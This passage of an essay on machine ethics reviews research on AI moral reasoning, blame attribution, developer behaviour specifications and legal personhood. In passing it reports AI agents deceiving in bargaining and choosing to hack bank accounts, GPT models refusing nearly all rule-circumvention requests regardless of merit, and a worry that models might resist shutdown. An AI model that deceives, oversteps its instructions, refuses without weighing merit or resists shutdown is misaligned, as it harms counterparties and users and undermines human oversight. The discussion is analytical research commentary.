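Passing these tests would show that a principle governs a model's behaviour. A principle can also govern the behaviour of something that isn't a person, so passing is no reason to hold the model morally responsible for what it does. When Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) that a model ought to do something, they mean that its failure to do so could justify blaming the user or developer. They make no claim about the model's own guilt or moral status.

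Competence might matter more to whether a model is a person. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar defines a person as someone who has valid claims against others and can therefore be wronged. He argues that almost any plausible account of personhood requires some ability to recognise and act on reasons. Newborn babies are again an obvious counterexample to this requirement, but if he is right, good test results would remove one objection to calling a model a person without establishing that it is one.

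### Whether models notice what matters

Until recently, most experiments measured performance. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a standard the researchers treated as correct. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent, and three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. They found only one paper that gave models raw information and required them to pick out the morally relevant details. Almost all the others used cases already written to make those details stand out.

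Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, examined how much this helps. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 against people recruited online. For each case, the models and people had to do five things:

- identify the morally relevant features
- weigh their importance
- explain why each one mattered
- reach an overall conclusion
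- say what further information would help

Other people then read the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

In the first experiment, 590 judges compared answers from people and language models on 12 cases from published datasets. No model did significantly worse than people at any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better at four. In the second, 586 judges compared answers on 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing them. No model differed significantly from people at explaining why features mattered or reaching a conclusion.

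The statistical method, called a Bradley–Terry model, gives each source of answers a score β and sets the score for people at zero. The probability that a judge prefers a model's answer to a person's is then:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 at identifying relevant features in the published cases and −0.35 in the new ones. Its chance of beating a human answer fell moderately, from 53% to 41%. These percentages understate how well the model would do against a typical person, because the researchers had selected the best of several human answers to each case. Professional philosophers, who answered only the new cases, did no better than other people. Either the task needs no training in philosophy or the judges could not recognise what such training adds.

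Newer models seem to have less trouble with irrelevant detail. Lazar, whose lab ran the 2025 study, describes a later experiment with 1,000 cases. Frontier models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added distractions, such as irrelevant facts or a surrounding chat transcript. The two lists largely agreed. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, failed badly with the distractions. Lazar thinks frontier models may have essentially solved the problem for short texts, but says the test may be too easy to tell good models apart.

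The new test compares each model with itself, so a model that overlooked the same feature both times would still do well. It also uses short cases, whereas the purchasing agent might have to connect a new order with the manager's remark about never paying, made two hundred emails earlier. Lazar suggests testing models on real agents' logs in which something morally relevant is known to have happened.

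### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores how a model reasons about a dilemma without prescribing a decision. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for a point that good reasoning must include to −3 for a seriously damaging one. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, checks the reasoning against the criteria. The main results concern the *thinking trace*, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Companies such as OpenAI usually release only a summary of this text.

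All 14 models did best at avoiding harmful or illegal advice, satisfying 72% to 86% of the criteria. They did much worse at explaining how to weigh conflicting considerations. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27% of those criteria, Claude Opus 4.1 43%, GPT-5 about 52% and Qwen3-235B 65%. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify the risk that students who relied too heavily on an AI chess tutor might play worse in the next tournament. Good scores in mathematics or programming did not predict good scores here.

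A further 150 scenarios tested whether models could reason within a named ethical theory. Models scored highest on average with Kantian ethics (65.9%), followed by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8%). They did significantly worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. *MoReBench* suggests that academic writing may discuss Kant and Bentham more often, or that training on human preferences may indirectly favour their theories.

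The Kantian score measures something like a student's ability to write an exam answer. The models were asked to use Kant's principle, and their answers satisfied about two thirds of what experts looked for. This does not show that a model would use the principle without being asked, or that its decision would follow from its reasoning. Across the 14 models, those with better thinking traces did not reliably give better final responses. The correlation was 0.21 on the ordinary scoring and 0.47 after correcting for length. Neither was statistically significant, although 14 models are too few to rule out a real connection.

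Low scores on the benchmark may also be due as much to the criteria as to the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines them. Lazar, who worked on the paper, explains that nobody knows how well people would do, because the experts' task was to write criteria and the models' task was to analyse a case. When the researchers gave models the experts' task, the models scored as high as 89% under the benchmark's own method. Many of the human criteria were ambiguous, and rewriting them more clearly also raised the models' original scores. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

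It is reasonable to conclude that a model knows what matters in a case if it can list what a good analysis should contain. But knowing this doesn't guarantee that it will reach the same verdict when another person tells the same story.

### Whether verdicts survive rewording

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decide who was at fault, then changed how the story was told while keeping the conflict the same.

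Minor edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is little more than random variation, since the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when asked the identical question again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. The models blamed the narrator more when the text added that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, and often also when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong.

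Some of these changes may be defensible. People who tell their own story tend to leave out what counts against them, so a careful reader might trust a neutral account more. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. In a separate test on 1,200 versions of the stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before rather than after the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt. The verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time, although the conflicts were the same.

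These figures probably exaggerate how often a model would change its verdict on a clear wrong such as the false promise. Verdicts changed most in ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had blamed nobody. In the test of instructions, the researchers deliberately gave ambiguous cases the same weight as each other kind. They did not measure how often people would change their minds under the same conditions.

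In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. People tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, and the models showed this bias more strongly. In a follow-up study, most models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model could advise a manager against sending a message and also against holding it back. The researchers traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

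*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) describes a similar weakness, in which a model's moral stance can follow the positive or negative wording of a proposal even when paraphrasing the proposal does not change that stance. The paper tested opinions about dilemmas, not instructions to an agent, so it does not show that a ban in the purchasing agent's instructions would fail in the same way.

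Training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model itself had scored. Afterwards it kept to its verdict when the testers reordered the material, and it hedged much less. But when it was given both sides' accounts of the same conflict, it still sided with the narrator each time in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

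A system can even be perfectly stable because it ignores the facts. Lazar and two colleagues asked models to help users get round rules, some legitimate and others unjust or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, whereas xAI's Grok was willing to help with most requests, including harmful ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the rules better. If the purchasing agent refused to send any message about payment, it would never make a false promise, but the ban on deceit would not explain its refusals.

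### Asking "what if everyone did this?"

Having a model ask Kant's question before it acts might improve its conduct. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this using GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch. The remaining fish breed, and the community survives if the fish last for 12 months.

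The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less left next month. Communities survived four months longer on average, excluding two combinations that had already reached the maximum. Each simulation also produced 29 more units of the resource.

This does not show that the models benefited from universalising their maxims, because the added sentence also contained the largest sustainable catch, which the agents would otherwise have had to calculate. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have given some agents only the number and others only the question. The agents also had a selfish reason to fish less, because overfishing would leave them with nothing to catch. In Kant's terms, an agent that acted for this reason would be following a hypothetical imperative. The false promise is a harder test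 because the firm can gain from it as long as other buyers stay honest.

The effect also depended on the model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full year without the reminder. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and all the Llama and Qwen models it tested did not, typically because they took more than 70% of the fish at the start. The reminder did not help the Llama-2 models or Qwen-2.5-7B.

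*Kant-Q* (2026) uses simple programs rather than language models. Its learning algorithm looks for the single action that works best if every agent takes it, so no agent can make an exception for itself. In a version of the GovSim fishery, each agent caught 120 tons over the year. Five agents that learned separately from a shared reward caught 113 tons on average, divided the fish unequally, and overfished in 16% of their monthly decisions.

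These programs look up actions in a table, and nobody would say that they are willing a universal law. A system can therefore follow the rule of acting as one would have everyone act without having any idea of the rule. But the method requires all the agents to be in the same position. The manufacturer and the valve supplier are in different positions, so someone would first have to decide which description of their dealings should apply to everyone, as with the maxims about Harry's oven.

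### Training on cases and training on reasons

A reminder in a prompt affects a model only while that prompt is in use, so developers who want lasting change have to train the model. Training matters because models have more ethical knowledge than their behaviour reflects. Snoswell and colleagues call this gap a "capability overhang" and hope that training can close it. Claude Opus 5's conduct over price-fixing in the vending-machine simulation may be an example of the overhang.

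The simplest method is to show the model many situations and reward the right response, but the model may learn little beyond those situations. *MoralReason* (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train models to reason within a chosen moral framework. The models then applied the framework to new scenarios, which suggests they did more than memorise. However, the training and test scenarios were all multiple-choice questions, which are very different from tasks such as placing orders and writing to suppliers.

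In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more demanding comparison in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. When they trained a model on situations resembling a test of its conduct in fictional dilemmas, it did better on that test but not on separate audits. When they instead trained a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct on the test fell almost to zero, even though the test required it to act rather than advise. Training on documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and why, also helped.

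These results suggest that developers should teach models why an act is wrong as well as which acts are wrong. They do not prove that the explanations made the difference, because stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, and a story need not include an explanation. Perhaps more varied material is enough to produce broader habits. To test this, researchers could train two models on the same varied situations, include explanations for only one, and compare their behaviour in unfamiliar settings.

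Even if the explanations were essential, someone would have to argue separately that the model had adopted them as its own reasons. Good generalisation alone would not justify attributing the purchasing agent's refusal to the agent itself.

Such success also appears to be unusual. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

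Lazar and his colleagues tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each set describing versions of the same thing from less to more desirable, and asked models to choose between these statements and unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose the more desirable versions more often. GLM 4.5 Base, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10% for coherence, while the best models with that training scored between 70% and 80%. Models were more coherent about subjects close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that outside those subjects the assistant's character weakens and the base model's incoherence returns, but his lab has not yet tested this.

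If he is right, a developer cannot infer from a model's honesty with customers that it will be honest with suppliers. The developer would have to test the purchasing agent in actual bargaining, where lying would get it the valves and the word "promise" might never come up.

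## How people, developers and lawmakers treat these systems

Suppose the purchasing agent passes its developer's tests but months later sends a supplier a false promise. The supplier will blame someone and may sue, even if philosophers still disagree about what a moral agent is. People already take moral advice from language models and blame AI systems for harm. Developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and legislatures have begun to decide what legal standing AI can have.

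### Moral advice from a machine

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best written by 68 philosophy students. Before learning that a machine was involved, participants rated its passages as better overall. On a scale from −10 (the machine is better every time) to +10 (the student is), the median was −1.4. The effect size was large (r = −0.64) because so many participants favored the machine's passages, though most did so only slightly. They also thought the machine's passages came from a more virtuous and trustworthy author, but not a more compassionate one.

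The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair. Four in five participants identified it more than half the time. Many said afterwards that they had recognized it by its word choice or length, and GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324 for the others. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. Style and quality are hard to separate completely, since a clearly written justification is partly a better one. Either way, the participants were rating texts, so their ratings are evidence of moral performance, not competence.

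Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with someone more demanding to match than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. However, the model's training data may have included some of his columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. In a pilot with 187 people, including clergy and academics who work on ethics, the two kinds of advice did not differ significantly in rated usefulness. When people had to choose, they took GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

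Their main experiment, with 642 people, tested how labelling advice as coming from an AI affects people's opinion of it. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whose advice they would want, choosing AI for 27.4% of them. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the advice without labels, and the figure was 53.7%. The difference between the first two groups is hard to interpret because the question also changed, from whose advice people would want to which advice was more useful. The second and third groups differed only in whether they saw labels, so the labels lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points.

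Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, appear to have found a stronger prejudice against AI than Meincke and colleagues did. They asked 153 people to read justifications for decisions, say whether they agreed, and guess whether a human or GPT-3.5, an older model, had written each one. In dilemmas like the one about pushing a man off a footbridge, people agreed more with the justifications the model had written (d = 0.49, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but less with those they *believed* a machine had written (d = 0.50), which Garcia and colleagues call an anti-AI bias. They did not assign these beliefs at random, however, so some people may first have disliked a justification and then guessed that a machine wrote it. Meincke and colleagues controlled the labels, so their estimate of the bias is better.

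According to *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations on moral questions influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did if the AI gave its reasoning, and less if it didn't. A reader can weigh an argument without knowing whether its author believes it or has any beliefs at all.

### Keeping a rule and making a decision

People are warier of machines that make moral decisions than of machines that follow decisions made by others. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call the second role *moral compliance*. Their example is a clothing manufacturer that has committed to international standards against forced labour. Software checks suppliers' disclosures and audit reports against those standards but does not decide whether forced labour is wrong.

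Across five studies, people rated AI more highly than humans at upholding existing moral rules. In one study of 302 people, AI received an average rating of 46.89 for upholding existing moral rules and 34.47 for making moral decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the preference for AI over human compliance officers to the motives people see in each. People suspect that a human officer may be protecting a friend in the sales department, but they assume that software has no self-interest.

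People seem fairly comfortable with the idea that a principle governs a system, but doubtful that the system adopts the principle as its reason. The purchasing agent's refusal to obtain goods by deceit would count as compliance, because the rule against doing so was settled long ago.

Trusting software because it has no motives is partly a mistake. A company that sells compliance software has its own interests, and it chooses what to train the software for. The bargaining agents that learned to deceive did so without greed. Kant denied the prudent merchant moral credit because of his motive, and he would also have found it odd to trust a machine because it has no motive.

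Some people see language models as more than rule-followers. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 758 people in Malaysia, most of them students. People who saw chatbots as more autonomous also tended to see them as better at telling right from wrong (β = 0.277, a small effect). But those who found chatbots intelligent or likeable also thought them more morally capable, without thinking them any more autonomous. In ordinary opinion, then, a system can be good at moral questions without being much of an agent. The survey asked people to imagine seeking advice and measured everything at one time, so it cannot show which of these impressions causes the others.

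### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a series of experiments in which people in Britain and the United States were told about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. In one version, the user ordered the hacking. In another, the user only told the system to make money, and it chose hacking as the means. In a third, the system also chose the goal, because it had worked out that money would give it influence. People rated the user's blame and the system's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

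| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Asked only for money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Set no goal | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The first two rows match the two versions of the valve case. People would presumably blame the manager most if the manager orders the false promise, but blame the agent more if the manager only writes "Get the valves by Friday". Blaming the agent conflicts with the view that an impersonal cause cannot share blame.

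People still blame an AI less than a person for the same decision. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants gave an AI about 74 points of blame for deciding to hack banks when a human asked it for money. When an AI made the request and a human decided to hack the banks, they gave the human about 94. Adding a developer who had skipped the security tests lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

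Another variation makes it doubtful that such ratings reflect anything about the system. Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, even though the user had asked only for money and had done exactly the same thing in the earlier version. A manufacturer might therefore reduce its customers' share of the blame by describing its system in more detail.

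Describing an AI system as having a mind may also shift blame from companies to the system. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, an experiment with about 100 people, participants led to see more of a mind in an AI held it more responsible (d = 0.35) and the company less responsible (d = −0.34). The evidence is weak because neither result would be significant under a stricter two-tailed test. But the direction of the results fits Véliz's concern that people could blame their tools. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes the same danger among users, who may excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided".

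The law does not let juries assign fault to software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping call that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI, and 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

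Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript began with the same division of responsibility: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The first then moved the AI's share to the company, and the second scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The third gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company 30%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's own share, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first juror's verdict and $75,000 under the third's.

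The third juror's response was common. Of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, 71 raised the share of blame given to the victim, the user or both. Some of that increase is arithmetic, since the remaining shares must add up to 100%. After allowing for proportional scaling, 26 of the 95 judgements where the calculation was possible still gave the victim or user extra blame. Philosophers who treat the purchasing agent as an impersonal cause conclude that responsibility stays with the people who built and deployed it. These jurors often shifted responsibility to others, and a cheated supplier could lose money as a result.

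The fault jurors assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to how much agency or feeling they attributed to the AI systems they used themselves (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11), so mistaking the AI for a person does not fully explain why some blamed it. Two thirds of the participants rated those systems' capacity for pleasure and pain at zero. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, because the term does not presuppose human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Jurors who assigned fault to the AI attributed more responsibility to it than this term presupposes.

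### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, rewritten in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. This is partly because it worries that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this does not help them, might generalise from this and put protecting itself before helping others. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties, and tries to explain them.

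*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises OpenAI's guidance for its models around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed advice on style and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

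Both companies therefore use rules, values and reasons, but they weight them differently. Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to hold the values as its own, which is close to applying a principle in the strongest sense. OpenAI starts from what other people want. If a manager ordered a false promise, that foundation would seem to conflict with OpenAI's value of minimising harm. The same order would conflict with Claude's own honesty, because Anthropic asks Claude to be honest with almost everyone it deals with.

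Neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's describes an autonomous will in Kant's sense. OpenAI's document ties the model to other people's purposes. Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to put support for human oversight above its other ethical values, and wants it to do so even if it rejects the argument for this. A moral agent in Kant's sense could not accept a law that was meant to bind it whether or not it agreed with the reasons.

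Neither company rests its approach on a claim that its models are moral agents. OpenAI gives a practical reason, that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Anthropic also has a practical reason, and its training results on older Claude models give that reason some support. It adds that people can sincerely try to be good without first settling what goodness ultimately is, and thinks Claude can do the same. It says it is highly uncertain about Claude's moral status. It compares Claude to an employee but admits that Claude cannot quit and receives no pay, which would be a serious ethical problem if Claude were a moral patient. Tonkens makes a similar complaint about makers who create an end in itself to serve human purposes, though Anthropic does not know whether it has done so.

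That uncertainty has begun to affect customers. Business Standard reports in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026) that Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases, so people may still lose their temper with a model, write dark fiction with it or test it for research.

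Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026). He argues that models will become very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

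The second objection could be right even if the first were wrong, because a model without feelings could still resist being switched off if it had learned that something like itself would resist. But the second objection applies better to the constitution than to the ban. Anthropic has trained models on documents about the constitution, which discusses Claude's possible moral status, whereas the ban tells customers what they may do. A company could also defend such a ban without taking a view on whether models suffer. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it dulls the sympathy people need in dealing with one another, and tormenting a chatbot for hours might do the same.

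### Legal persons and liable companies

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects, among other things. These lists suggest that the legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as for AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, covers only AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying, and keep liability for harm with humans and companies.

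The Ohio bill's declaration about sentience adds little to its other provisions. Companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing, so a lack of feeling does not rule out legal personhood. A legislature can decide who may own property but not whether a machine can suffer.

In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal was meant to compensate victims rather than to recognise any dignity in the robots. Many experts in AI and law objected in an open letter the following year, and by 2020 the Parliament no longer saw a need to give AI systems legal personality. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who shares Véliz's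 worry about blame. Electronic personhood would also do little for a victim unless somebody gave the robot money or insurance.

Without electronic persons, a court has to connect the harm to someone who can pay. Nguyen and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first treats the AI system like an employee. When an employee negligently injures someone at work, the law adds the employee's share of fault to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer past the threshold at which it could have to pay all the damages. The second treats the system as a product. Under strict product liability, a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the EU will apply this rule to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

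Product liability fits harm caused by something that is not a person better than employer liability does. Employer liability makes an employer answer for an employee's fault, so a court that applied it to the purchasing agent would have to pretend that the agent could be at fault. Strict product liability requires only that a defective product caused harm. However, treating the agent like an employee has a sensible effect on incentives, because a firm that replaced its human buyers with software could not escape liability by saying that the software had acted on its own.

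Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, in certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and, in some cases, assisted or failed to discourage suicide or violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts can decide what OpenAI knew,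 what it promised and whether it took enough care without asking whether ChatGPT is a moral agent.

Regulating AI systems before they cause harm does not depend on whether they are persons either. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by the risk they pose. Czyszczoń thinks Moor's four kinds of ethical agent are still a useful starting point for lawmakers, but would add a rating of how complex, autonomous and predictable a system is, because a system that keeps learning may change after it is approved. His proposal is purely conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that regulators could score these properties consistently. Still, engineers can investigate all three in an AI purchasing agent without deciding whether it is a person.

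### Relying on a system without settling what it is

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, defends this practice on philosophical grounds. He assumes that language models have no moral agency and argues that nobody needs to prove otherwise before using them in morally important work. His test is whether a system reliably behaves much as a human moral agent would. It should respond to the relevant facts, accept correction and give people explanations they can assess. A system that met this test would be a "causal proxy for human moral action", and responsibility would probably lie with its designers, the companies involved and regulators. His main example is a self-driving public bus.

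The weak point is the word "reliably". Brophy admits that several of his ten criteria, including openness to correction, are hard to measure outside controlled conditions. He also accepts explanations that a model constructs after making a decision, as long as they are sound. Such an explanation may satisfy a passenger who wants to know whether the bus did the right thing, but it is less useful to an engineer who needs to predict what the bus will do, because an explanation that played no part in one decision is a poor guide to later ones.

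Even so, institutions already work in roughly the way he recommends. Nyilasy and colleagues mention banks that use AI to look for fraud and money laundering, and public bodies that use it to fight corruption in procurement. These systems apply rules with a moral purpose, and the people who rely on them can check the results, correct mistakes and take responsibility for both. Nobody first had to establish whether the software was a person. In practice, then, a system evidently doesn't have to be a person for people to use it to apply a principle, at least where the rule is settled and someone remains accountable.

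Successful use of such a system cannot show whether it really is an impersonal cause. For centuries, slave-owning societies relied on enslaved people to keep accounts, raise children and follow moral rules, while the law wrongly denied that they were persons.
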